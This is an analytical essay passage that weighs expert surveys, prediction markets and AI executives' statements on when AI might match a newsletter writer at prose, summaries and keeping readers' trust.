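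These are good replies to the charge that worried researchers inflated the risk figures, which was her main concern, but they are less conclusive about dates. A researcher who thinks human-level machines are a century away may find a survey about the future of AI pointless and skip it, and Grace's check on the risk estimates can't show whether many did.

The biases AI Impacts could measure suggest, if anything, that the published dates are too late. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited, so their lower response rate can't change the totals much.

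The shortage of respondents from the leading AI companies probably shifts the forecasts in the same direction. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared survey answers from staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with those from American adults. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of four-fifths or more of the work they do now. Only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs. This doesn't show how far company researchers differ from academic ones, since the comparison group was the general public. Anthropic's staff also have a financial interest in fast progress, and people who expect it are more likely to apply for a job there. But the staff can see unreleased systems that most survey respondents can't, so leaving them out removes some well-informed forecasts as well as some biased ones.

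Grace concedes that experts' predictions change with the wording of the question and vary so much that most must be fairly inaccurate. She argues that the survey is still worth running because governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of a large group of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. That is a reasonable defence of asking researchers, but it gives no reason to prefer 2042 to 2098.

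### A small poll with an "already" option

The 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 could answer that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, which the AI Impacts method cannot record. 22.3% chose that answer, and 24.3% expected AGI within two years. Playtech reports that another 19.4% expected it in three to five years, so the median answer falls somewhere around 2029 to 2031.

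This is more than a decade earlier than the HLMI date from the 2024 survey, but the standard is much lower. AGI in the Cybernews sense has to match a well-trained person at intellectual tasks, including some outside its original training, but it doesn't have to do physical work, cost less than a human worker or be better than people at everything. So a researcher could consistently say that AGI exists and that HLMI is 20 years away.

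Even if Cybernews had drawn its small sample at random, the 22.3% could easily be anywhere from 14% to 30% among all researchers. Its entry rules were also looser than those of the AI Impacts surveys, because researchers could qualify with a preprint, a paper that has not yet passed peer review. Cybernews ran the poll on 1–9 October 2026, almost two years after the latest AI Impacts survey, so some of the difference may reflect what researchers had seen AI do in the meantime.

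Respondents were less confident about how AGI would arrive. Just over half (52.4%) thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. About 68 of the 103 respondents said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and about 54 said it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 said both. These people may expect the breakthrough soon, believe it has already happened, or have answered one question without thinking about the other, as researchers seem to have done with tasks and occupations.

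## Separate estimates for language and social skills

A single date for "every occupation" doesn't show which ability is limiting machines. Forecasters who date each ability separately can consistently expect good prose soon and trusted relationships much later. The consultancy McKinsey published expert estimates of this kind in 2017, before ChatGPT, and again in 2023, after its release. In 2013, two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning specialist Michael Osborne, instead listed the abilities they thought would delay automation. They reassessed the list ten years later.

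### What changed after ChatGPT

A chart in McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI* compares the two sets of estimates of when technology might reach human-level performance. These are the approximate median estimates for five of the abilities, matched with the parts of the newsletter writer's job that seem to need them most.

| Ability | Where the newsletter writer needs it | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Change |
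|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language generation | Writing the issue | – | – | None |
| Natural-language understanding | Reading studies and readers' letters | 2055 | 2025 | 30 years earlier |
| Creativity | Finding a new subject or angle | 2048 | 2023 | 25 years earlier |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | Judging whether a study supports its conclusion | 2043 | 2023 | 20 years earlier |
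| Coordination with multiple agents | Dealing with sources, editors and readers | 2045 | 2035 | 10 years earlier |

The expected order of the two skills also changed. In 2017 the experts expected machines to coordinate with others about ten years before they understood language. By 2023 they expected coordination to come about ten years after language understanding. In these estimates, the view that machines will master language before social skills appeared only once there was a machine that was good with language.

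Coordination is a rough stand-in for social skill. A system could arrange a meeting between twelve people without any of them trusting it, but the newsletter writer depends much more on trust than on scheduling. If earning trust is harder than coordinating people, the 2035 estimate is too early in her case.

The estimate for generating language didn't move, which is odd because fluent text was the most obvious thing about ChatGPT. Perhaps the 2017 experts had already given it an early date, because news agencies were by then using software to turn company results into short reports. They seem to have thought that the hard part was understanding what a text means, and their estimate for that changed the most.

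Three years later, the 2025 date for understanding language looks reasonable if the comparison is with a typical adult. Chatbots can explain a long document and answer follow-up questions about it, which many adults would struggle to do. The 2023 date for reasoning looks too early, because chatbots that year still made elementary mistakes. Creativity is harder to judge, for reasons that Frey and Osborne's work illustrates.

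Several of the 2023 estimates were hardly forecasts, since an expert who said that year that machines would be creative by about 2023 was describing chatbots already in use. Of the dates in the table, only 2035 required the experts to look far ahead. There is little reason to trust it to within a few years, because the estimate for understanding language had just moved by three decades in six years, and McKinsey says that some estimates moved by 40 years. McKinsey also advises companies on new technology, so it has a commercial interest in making that technology seem urgent. The estimates are most useful as a record of how much one product changed expert opinion.

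### Why Frey and Osborne thought social work was safe

Frey and Osborne's 2013 working paper became famous for estimating that 47% of jobs were exposed to advances in machine learning and robotics. They also thought that people would keep the work that needed creativity, social intelligence or unstructured manual skill, unless technology made "major leaps". They rated journalists as low risk.

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, their 2023 reappraisal, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne explain that the state of chatbots had persuaded them that social intelligence was an obstacle to automation. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum introduced ELIZA, which kept conversations going by turning people's statements into questions. Decades later, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges in a Turing test, in which judges chat with hidden partners and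 guess which ones are human. It did so by posing as a boy from Odessa with poor English, which excused its strange replies. Because programs were this bad at basic written conversation, jobs that needed human social skills seemed safe.

So the social obstacle to automation identified in 2013 was largely a language obstacle. This fits McKinsey's 2017 estimates, where understanding language had the latest date of any ability dated in the table. It also means that a program that could hold a good conversation would undermine much of the case that work requiring social skills was safe.

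Frey and Osborne accept this. They now think that if people can do a task remotely, AI can potentially do it too. In 2013 they wrote that a computer could in principle make subtle jokes if it had a large database of human jokes and a way to score its own attempts. LLMs have both, because they learn from huge amounts of text and developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. The results were still uneven in 2023. When a user asked ChatGPT for a scene from the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry has to learn a sorting algorithm, it produced a passable joke about monkeys and comedians, but it also had the audience laugh when Elaine simply ordered a chicken salad.

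Frey and Osborne now think the remaining social obstacle is mostly in-person contact. LLMs don't have bodies, and Frey and Osborne expect people who can win others over in person to become more valuable as machines take over written contact. They point out that some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and think trust built through personal relationships probably helps. They expect telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to disappear. They expect people to keep handling long-standing relationships, which benefit from meeting in person, unless AI makes major leaps.

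### A long relationship at a distance

The newsletter writer is hard to place in this scheme. Her relationship with readers lasts for years, which suggests that it will stay human. But nearly all of it happens in writing, with people she has never met, so the rule about remote tasks implies that a machine should be able to take it over.

The evidence for the human side comes mainly from people who meet in person, such as doctors and their patients. Frey and Osborne also mention venture capital investors, who could no longer form informal impressions in meetings when the pandemic forced them to work remotely, so they relied instead on their networks and on partners they had worked with before. This suggests that it's hard to judge strangers from a distance. But newspaper columnists have won the trust of strangers through print alone, so lasting relationships don't always require physical presence.

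A defender of the original view could say that readers' trust still depends indirectly on the writer having a body, because a columnist can be embarrassed or lose a career and an AI system can't. Experiments on empathy and trust can test whether readers feel this way, but a preference for human writers wouldn't show that machines lack any skill.

Frey and Osborne's rule of thumb is that the more transactional a relationship is, the easier it is to automate. Their example is Amazon, which gives leading brands such as Nestlé and Procter & Gamble a human account manager and uses AI to negotiate smaller contracts that might not be worth a person's time. Writers with many readers face a similar problem. If a newsletter writer with 10,000 subscribers spent a 40-hour week only on her readers, she could give each of them about 14 seconds. An AI system could reply to all of them at length and remember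 what it had told each one.

Her readership as a whole is more like the Nestlé account, because a bad issue reaches everyone at once. So she might let a machine answer individual letters years before she trusted it with the newsletter, even though answering a worried reader seems more personal.

### Relationships that depend on accuracy

Frey and Osborne's other reason for keeping people in charge of long relationships is that language models make errors. They doubt that companies will soon leave valued customers to a system that regularly hallucinates, or confidently makes things up. In Google's first video of its chatbot Bard, the chatbot wrongly claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, and the share price of Google's parent company fell sharply. ChatGPT falsely implicated a law professor in a sexual harassment case.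 According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the reappraisal, *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets*, firms will mostly keep a human in the loop because of such errors.

This is a forecast of adoption, not feasibility. Its argument also makes social skill depend on accuracy. If developers reduced hallucinations until a system made no more mistakes than a careful professional, this objection to letting it deal with long-standing customers would disappear, even though the system would be no better at understanding people. For the newsletter, progress on reliable summaries could therefore bring forward the date for keeping readers, so anyone who dates the two abilities separately should not treat them as independent.

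Frey and Osborne expected hallucinations to last. They thought the best LLMs might already be close to the technology's limits, because developers had used so much of the available text. They noted that many people expected the long improvement in computer chips to level off by about 2025, and that training GPT-4 had cost over $100 million when nobody had proved the business would be profitable.

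Events since 2023 have contradicted this part of the reappraisal. Companies have spent far more on AI than they had by then, and the best models of 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4. The wider forecast is harder to judge because it applied only "in the absence of major breakthroughs." Frey and Osborne don't define a breakthrough, so almost any result is compatible with the forecast. A defender could count the newer methods of training models to reason as a breakthrough, while a critic could call them ordinary progress and conclude that the forecast had failed.

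Their distinction between kinds of error has held up better. They say in a footnote that hallucinations may be fixable where there is a clear test of truth. A system can search the web to check that a study it cites exists, but it has no equally simple way to check that a summary has kept the one caveat that matters, such as that a trial included only men under 40. The newsletter writer earns her readers' trust largely by avoiding this second kind of error.

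### Average talent and the best

In 2023, McKinsey's experts thought machines were already about as creative as people, while Frey and Osborne thought creativity would remain an obstacle for the foreseeable future. Both groups had seen the same chatbots, and they seem to disagree mainly about what counts as creative and which people a machine has to outperform.

Frey and Osborne argue that LLMs "compete with average human talent rather than with superstars". They reason that a model needs so much text that most of it has to come from ordinary writers, which moves its output towards the average. They expect AI could write another Batman plot, though without human help it would be dull and full of holes. They don't expect it could write *The Seventh Seal*, Ingmar Bergman's film about a knight who plays chess with Death. They also cite a crowdsourcing experiment in which AI's solutions had potentially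 high financial value but were generally less novel than people's.

Their deeper argument is that it is unclear what developers should reward if the aim is to make something entirely new. In the board game Go, a program can improve by trying to win, and in 2016 one found new moves while beating the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. No comparable score would have led a program to Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal that he presented as a work of art.

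The argument about goals is stronger than the one about averages. A model that learns from average text need not write average text, because developers can train it to prefer the answers that good judges like best. Frey and Osborne discuss this kind of training but thought that it took too much labour, and might no longer be working, so it would not make much difference. The problem of goals is harder to solve this way, because judges can reward prose they already recognise as good but may mark down something original for breaking the rules they apply.

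How much this matters for the newsletter depends on the standard it has to meet. The newsletter doesn't require a new art form, and explaining a new vaccine trial clearly means recombining existing ideas, which Frey and Osborne think AI does well. But her readers chose her over many other people who could explain the trial. If they did so because she notices things that others miss, average talent won't be enough to replace her.

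A language model could reduce a writer's income even if it doesn't write as well as she does. Frey and Osborne compare LLMs to satellite navigation, which let drivers who barely knew a city compete with experienced taxi drivers. Frey and his colleagues found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10% when Uber entered a city. LLMs may likewise increase competition among writers by helping weaker ones produce adequate work, while the time people have for reading stays much the same. A fall in her income would therefore be poor evidence that a model writes as well as she does, since the competition could come from other people who use one.

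### Replacing the job without copying it

Lists of abilities can miss automation that removes the need for a task instead of copying how people do it. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters, who once carried ladders and torches through American towns. Their job would have looked safe because no machine of the day could climb a lamppost. But the first electric street lights had a switch on each lamp, which made the job so easy that children could do it on their way to school. Later, engineers controlled the lights from substations, and most of the work disappeared.

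Something similar could happen to newsletters. A person worried about blood pressure might stop reading a weekly column and ask a chatbot about his own case at any time. If enough readers did this, the newsletter could close before any machine had written a column worth subscribing to or kept an audience for five years. A forecast of when the columnist's job will disappear could therefore come true decades before a forecast of when AI will do that job as well as she does.

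Frey and Osborne didn't expect a change like the arrival of substations in the near future, because they thought it would need new breakthroughs.

### How far behind is social skill?

After ChatGPT's release, McKinsey's experts estimated a gap of about ten years between AI understanding language and coordinating with others. Frey and Osborne give no figure, but their argument implies that there may be almost no gap for remote contact, since they already considered such work potentially automatable in 2023. It also implies that the gap will last for relationships that rely on meeting in person until there is a breakthrough, whose date they don't estimate.

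The newsletter writer's work is nearly all remote, so on these views she should expect social skill to follow language by between zero and about ten years. The evidence for this range is weak. The upper figure is based on an ability that only loosely resembles keeping readers. The lower one comes from a general rule about remote work, and Frey and Osborne themselves make an exception to it for long-standing relationships. The two sources are also not fully independent, because both revised their views in 2023 in response to the same few chatbots.

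## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

AI Impacts offered researchers $50 for their answers, regardless of accuracy. People who run forecasting panels and prediction platforms try to reward accuracy instead. They write down in advance what will count as the event (the resolution criteria), return to the same questions later, and score the forecasts once the outcome is known. Unlike a one-off survey, this shows over time which forecasters have been right.

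The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and see the combined prediction. Both have collected forecasts about AI writing, but neither has asked when a machine could do all of the newsletter writer's job.

### How the expert panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel (LEAP) of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy who receive a new survey every month. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. For the second survey, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, and the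 median superforecaster spends 90.

The institute ties part of forecasters' pay to a scoring rule that rewards them most, on average, for reporting the probabilities they believe. A common rule gives a forecaster a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the probability she reported and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose she believes the chance is 70%. If she reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 90%, it rises to 0.25.

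Paying forecasters for accuracy works well for events a year or two away, but a payment in 2050 is unlikely to change anyone's answer today. The institute therefore also asks short-term questions, identifies who answers them most accurately, and looks at those people's long-term forecasts. This is sensible, but someone who is good at predicting next year's test scores may be no better than others at predicting the middle of the century.

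Only a few hundred of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's sampling lists joined, so LEAP could also have a biased sample. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the people they had set out to recruit, and their main conclusions didn't change. They also found few differences between the four kinds of expert. This is some evidence against the idea that the AI Impacts dates are late because company researchers are missing, but LEAP's industry group covers many well-funded AI firms as well as the few leading ones.

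### AGI by 2050, on one condition

The panel's main long-range forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

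Panellists first gave the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen, if it does. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047.

Quoting 2050 without its condition makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. For a typical expert, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), halfway between the forecast's 50% and 75% points. These figures are approximate, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

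Even 2050 is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts respondents gave for all tasks, even though their standard included physical work and LEAP's didn't. LEAP has a different mix of experts, and its panellists also had to allow time for their colleagues to agree. But the wording may matter more, because the institute asked about "every" non-physical occupation, and AI Impacts found that researchers give much later dates for occupations than for tasks.

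This definition covers the newsletter writer's occupation, and it requires the system to be better than nine in ten professional writers. However, the system could fail at a tenth of her tasks and still qualify. If those tasks included admitting mistakes to readers and winning back the ones who left, AGI could arrive by this definition before a machine could do her job.

### Novels in three scenarios

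LEAP has one question that directly includes writing. In the first survey, panellists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone used it.

| Scenario | Writing | Customer service | Average expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Respectable short stories; novels still need heavy rewriting | Resolves most complaints alongside human staff | 28% |
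| Moderate | 100,000-word novels a mainstream publisher could release after normal editing | Can replace nearly all staff, if customers don't object in principle | 49% |
| Rapid | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize | No human worker does better | 23% |

The first version of the paper described the last figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the institute had asked panellists what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid" best matched the progress they had seen. The blogger titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that even a perfectly rational forecaster would answer this question differently from one about the chance of rapid progress.

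Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 15% to choose it, because people disagree. Her expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%, which is the best answer under the squared-error rule that titotal says the institute used. Under an absolute-error rule, her best answer would be 15%, so neither rule would lead her to report her own probability of 20%.

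The institute corrected the wording, and the paper now gives 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". This makes the description accurate but doesn't show how respondents understood the question. The scenarios ran to several pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. If panellists answered it as written, the 23% may well overstate how likely they thought rapid progress was, as in the example above. If they misread it, the original description may have been closer to what they meant.

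The institute chose the odd wording because it can count votes in 2030, whereas nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress". Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, also argued that asking a stubborn panellist to predict what his colleagues will say is useful because it separates their views from his. titotal replies that you can't separate the two with a single number, and suggests asking for both. That seems right, and it would take one extra question. The mistake barely affects the rest of the paper, as titotal accepts.

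Even after the correction, these answers can't give a date for good fiction, because each scenario bundles novels with medical research, driverless taxis and household robots. A panellist could expect prize-winning novels by 2030 and still choose "moderate" because she doubts the robots. One wrote that the moderate scenario already looked achievable, but added, "I'm less sure of the robot part." Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the reporting error, objects that even the slow scenario includes robots that load dishwashers, and that panellists who expected less had no lower option.

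### Memory, mistakes and company

Other LEAP forecasts are relevant to summaries and to keeping readers. In the second survey, panellists predicted what percentage of their colleagues would still see certain weaknesses as serious at the end of 2030. The median expert predicted 20% for poor long-term memory, 35% for hallucination, and 55% for a group of problems that includes failing to notice one's own errors and not knowing when to ask for help.

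If the experts are right, a language model writing a column in 2030 will probably recall what it told readers in January but may not detect errors in it. That would be a serious fault in a newsletter, because readers can forgive a mistake more easily when the writer finds and corrects it. But the experts disagreed a lot, and the middle half of their answers on hallucination ran from 20% to 60%.

The panel also forecast what share of American adults will say they use AI for companionship at least once a day. The median expert expected 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040, up from 6% in a July 2025 poll. Daily use doesn't show that AI is as good a companion as a person, and part of the rise could come from a change in wording. Respondents to the July 2025 poll decided for themselves what "companionship" meant, while the resolution criteria also allow polls about emotional support or social interaction.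 Someone who asks a chatbot for comfort after a bad day might say no to the old question and yes to a broader one.

In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI will make people better or worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. About 68% of experts, 67% of the public and 51% of superforecasters expected people to get worse. The question was about human skill, so the answers don't show when respondents expect AI to relate to people as well as people do. Someone could expect this decline whether they think chatbots are good company or poor company that people use anyway. The institute asked the same question about creative thinking but left the results out of its summary.

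### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus forecasts cover narrower events than LEAP's, and several are closer to the newsletter writer's work.

| Event | Forecast as of | Forecasters | Median date or probability | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI-generated book on the New York Times bestseller list | July 2025 | 98 | March 2029 | November 2026 to March 2034 |
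| Same event | October 2025 | 99 | October 2029 | – |
| Book by a language model on the list before 2030 | October 2025 | 270 | 52% | – |
| New York Times article that the paper says is entirely AI-written | Before October 2025 | 14 | 45% in 2026–27; 25% in 2028–29; 22% in 2030 or later | – |
| AI-written paper in a top-50 scientific journal | Before October 2025 | 23 | September 2028 | April 2026 to June 2033 |
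| Accurate, complete AI summaries of books commonly available | December 2024 | 21 | August 2025 | November 2024 to February 2027 |
| AI able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030 | December 2024 | 402 | 99% | – |

These forecasters expected machines to master book summaries several years before writing a bestseller. On Metaculus' question about summaries, they gave a 25% chance that this would happen before mid-November 2024, so they thought it quite possible that models could already do it. Only 21 people answered that question, but the 402 who answered Metaculus' question on reading a novel were almost certain. Both forecasts depend heavily on what counts as "accurate" or "reliably".

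The median forecast on Metaculus' question on the first AI-generated bestseller (2022) was almost the same in October 2025 as in December 2024. It started at 20 October 2029, moved seven months earlier by July 2025, and was back at 25 October 2029 by October. LLMs improved a great deal over those ten months, so forecasters may think something other than prose quality is delaying a bestseller. They may also have stopped paying attention, since only one more person took part in that time.

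Forecasts from small crowds also shift easily. With 131 forecasters, Metaculus showed a 40% chance that AI will mainly write at least a quarter of the number-one fiction bestsellers by 2050. The figure was 25% with 132 forecasters.

A median date of October 2029 implies slightly more than a 50% chance that the event happens before 2030. Metaculus' separate question about nearly the same event, a book written by a language model, stood at 65% in December 2024. By October 2025 it had fallen to 52%, which agrees with the median date. The earlier gap may have arisen because different people answered the two questions, or because "AI-generated" suggested less human help than "written by a language model".

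### How the rules decide the date

A few words in a question's rules can change the forecast a lot. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will an AI agent write a New York Times bestselling book by end of 2028?* pays out only if the cover credits the AI, so ghost-writing doesn't count. In April 2026, traders on a related market gave a 32% chance that AI would write a bestselling work of fiction entirely by itself by April 2028. On another, they gave a 95% chance that a novel from one of the five biggest publishers would turn out to be AI-written by 2028. Traders seem much more confident that AI will write published novels than that it will write a bestseller without human help.

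They also gave AI only a 75% chance of being able to write a "passable" novel before 2028. If a major publisher will almost certainly have released an AI-written novel by about then, AI should be at least as likely to be able to write a passable one, unless publishers release novels that aren't passable. Different people trade on each market, and they can earn little play money by correcting such gaps.

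Requiring disclosure of AI authorship can halve the forecast probability of success. For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that AI can write a good enough book by 2030, a 60% chance that such a book sells enough copies, and a 50% chance that the public learns AI wrote it. The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27% if the rules require disclosure and 54% if they don't. Two forecasters who agree on these probabilities but apply different rules could therefore give different years for when success becomes 50% likely, one before 2030 and one after.

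Rules about how much of the text AI must write have a similar effect. Krass reports in *AI-Assisted Writing* that researchers have found AI-assisted books are flooding the market for genre fiction. If a novelist uses an LLM for a first draft and rewrites half of it, traders could argue for months about whether AI wrote the book. On another Manifold market, about whether a book credited to an AI would reach the list by the end of 2025, one trader asked whether the AI had to be named on the spine or whether a mention in the acknowledgements would be enough.

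That market also covered the top five books in each of 11 categories, so a short advice book would have counted as much as a long novel. A forecaster who considered only fiction would have missed what might be the easiest way onto the list.

The question about a New York Times article depends even more on people's choices, mainly on whether editors will want to publish an article written by an LLM. LLMs can already write a short news report, so an editor could make the event happen this week by publishing one as a labelled experiment.

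Stricter rules can't make every question about AI resolvable. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible forecasting questions, notes that Metaculus wants explicit, rigorous wording while Manifold accepts almost anything. Its compilers judged that some questions about AI couldn't be resolved with reasonable effort. "Good prose" is similarly hard to judge, so question writers choose events that anyone can check, such as a place on a bestseller list, even though these also depend on marketing and readers' attitudes.

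### How accurate have the forecasters been?

LEAP's experts have been too cautious on technical tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports their forecasts from late 2025 for a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the 14% forecast amounted to about two. The forecast was still badly wrong, but a gap of about three problems is less dramatic than the percentages and dates suggest.

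Something similar happened in spring 2026 with the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task, in human expert time, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

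These examples can exaggerate the bias, because forecasts that are too low can be shown to be wrong sooner. If AI reaches a 2030 target in 2026, we know then that the forecast was too low, but we can't know that a forecast for 2030 was too high until that year. The fairest evidence comes from *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), in which the Forecasting Research Institute checked short-term forecasts from an earlier project. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages).

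QuALITY matters most for the newsletter, since a writer has to understand a long report before summarising it. Together with the essay milestone, which machines very probably reached early, it suggests that forecasters may also have set dates that are too late for reading and for competent prose.

It is less clear whether forecasters also underestimate progress toward excellent prose or readers' trust. A computer can mark the answers on all the tests where they underestimated progress, so developers can train a model on thousands of similar problems and see immediately whether it has improved. Developers have no comparable way to score whether readers would miss a column if it stopped, and faster progress cannot shorten the time it takes to see whether readers stay.

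Events that depend on the public may come later than forecasters expect. At one point traders gave a 43% chance that a book claiming to be by an AI would reach the New York Times bestseller list by the end of 2025, and none did. A single miss at 43% is not evidence of bias, but forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would progress at programming could still overestimate how quickly readers will accept its writing. The institute could begin to test this by asking its panel to predict the result of a blind comparison between AI and human columns, and it could score those predictions within months.

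## Predictions and bets by AI executives, critics, writers and editors

The Forecasting Research Institute scores its panel's accuracy, but usually no one scores the people who predict AI's future in essays and interviews. Some of them, though, know things that panellists don't. Executives at AI companies use new systems before the public can, and writers and editors know what readers pay for. Both groups also have money at stake, since executives need investors to believe in rapid progress and writers could lose income to it.

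### Amodei on extremely good novels

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He defined it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including writing. It could prove unsolved mathematical theorems, write "extremely good novels" and build difficult software from scratch. It would also outperform the most capable people at anything a person can do remotely, which would cover nearly all of the newsletter writer's job.

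Amodei named an earliest date and gave no probability, so he isn't wrong if 2026 ends without such a system. In January 2026 he repeated the definition, including the part about novels, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Fortune (2026), he thought then that powerful AI might come within one to two years, which moves the earliest date to 2027 or 2028. Someone can repeat a forecast of "perhaps in a year or two" every year without ever being shown wrong, so it is much less useful than a probability for a fixed year.

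AI has not gained the abilities in his definition all at the same time. In the summer of 2026, AI solved problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve, according to *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature*, a November 2026 essay in The Algorithmic Bridge. No AI novel seems to have had comparable success. For *I asked AI to write a novel. It's not so bad*, Corn (2026) gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude a one-paragraph plot about a failed novelist who secretly publishes a chatbot's book. Claude produced a fifteen-chapter novel within minutes.

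David Corn judged that the novel "isn't so bad". He is a journalist whose work AI might replace, and his magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so he had little reason to praise a chatbot's writing. But he was asking whether some readers would welcome such a book and perhaps pay for it, a much lower standard than Amodei's.

Amodei's essay also gives a reason to expect readers' trust to come later than good prose. He lists things that greater intelligence can't speed up much, and one is the pace of the outside world, including "anything involving communicating with people".

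### Altman on stories and poems

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been both too cautious and too enthusiastic about creative machines. In 2014, before OpenAI existed, he told a conference that computers were "nowhere near" being good at cases requiring judgment, creativity or empathy, according to Fortune (2023). Nine years later, OpenAI's GPT-4 was writing bedtime stories and song lyrics.

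In March 2025 Sam Altman announced a new model that was "good at creative writing" and posted its 1,184-word story about AI and grief. He wrote that it was the first time AI writing had really struck him. Daily Dot (2025) reported that many readers online harshly criticized the story, and the critic Michelle Santiago Cortes called it mediocre prose. The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* raised the possibility that his praise was an attempt to sell subscriptions.

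Altman's criticism of his own product is more convincing, because he had no commercial reason to make it. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reports that in January 2026 he said of GPT-5.2's writing, "I think we just screwed that up". OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and he hoped that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5. So how well a model writes depends partly on whether its developer makes writing a priority, and its writing can get worse while its other abilities improve.

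AI Apps for Authors reports that OpenAI said its next default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, was better at stories and articles. In September, Sudowrite (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra "sounds a bit more human" than earlier GPT models. The company, which sells AI tools to novelists and so has a reason to recommend the model, said it still had a lot to learn about how the model handled long fiction.

Altman made his main forecast about literature in October 2025, when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him how good GPT-6 would be at poetry in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Cowen guessed that within a year OpenAI would have a model able to match the median poem by Pablo Neruda, the Chilean Nobel laureate. On a scale of 1 to 10, Cowen expected AI to reach 8.8 within a few years but doubted that it would ever reach 10. Altman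 expected a model to write "a real poet's okay poem" but wouldn't say whether it would be GPT-6 or GPT-7. He added, "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care."

Cowen's forecast about the median Neruda poem is the only one that had a deadline, which passed in October 2026. According to Wisdom of Crowds, he has told an audience that LLMs already write poems that good, so he at least would count the forecast as correct. Altman's forecasts can't yet be proven wrong because they have no dates.

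Their disagreement about the 10 matters more than the dates. Developers often train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. Cowen worried that a poem may be great for reasons that no rubric includes, in which case more training on rubrics could even make a 10 less likely. Altman replied that people who can't write a 10 may still recognise one, which could be enough to train a model. Cowen answered that perhaps only humanity as a whole decides what is a 10, through a slow and slightly mysterious historical process.

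If Cowen is right about that process, developers can't train on its results until long after the poem appears. Newsletters are easier to train for because readers show every week whether they want to keep reading. Developers could train on those decisions without knowing what makes a column good, but the system might become better at holding attention than at informing people.

Altman's "you won't care" is a prediction about readers, and it could come true even if machines write perfectly. He compares poetry to chess, where people still want to play other people although computers are far stronger. The Decoder's *Sam Altman predicts AI will create flawless poetry* quotes his earlier bet that human-made content will rise in value "dramatically". In the Cowen interview, he also said that people trust other people much more than AI, "even if they shouldn't", and that society may take far longer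 to get comfortable with AI than AI takes to get good.

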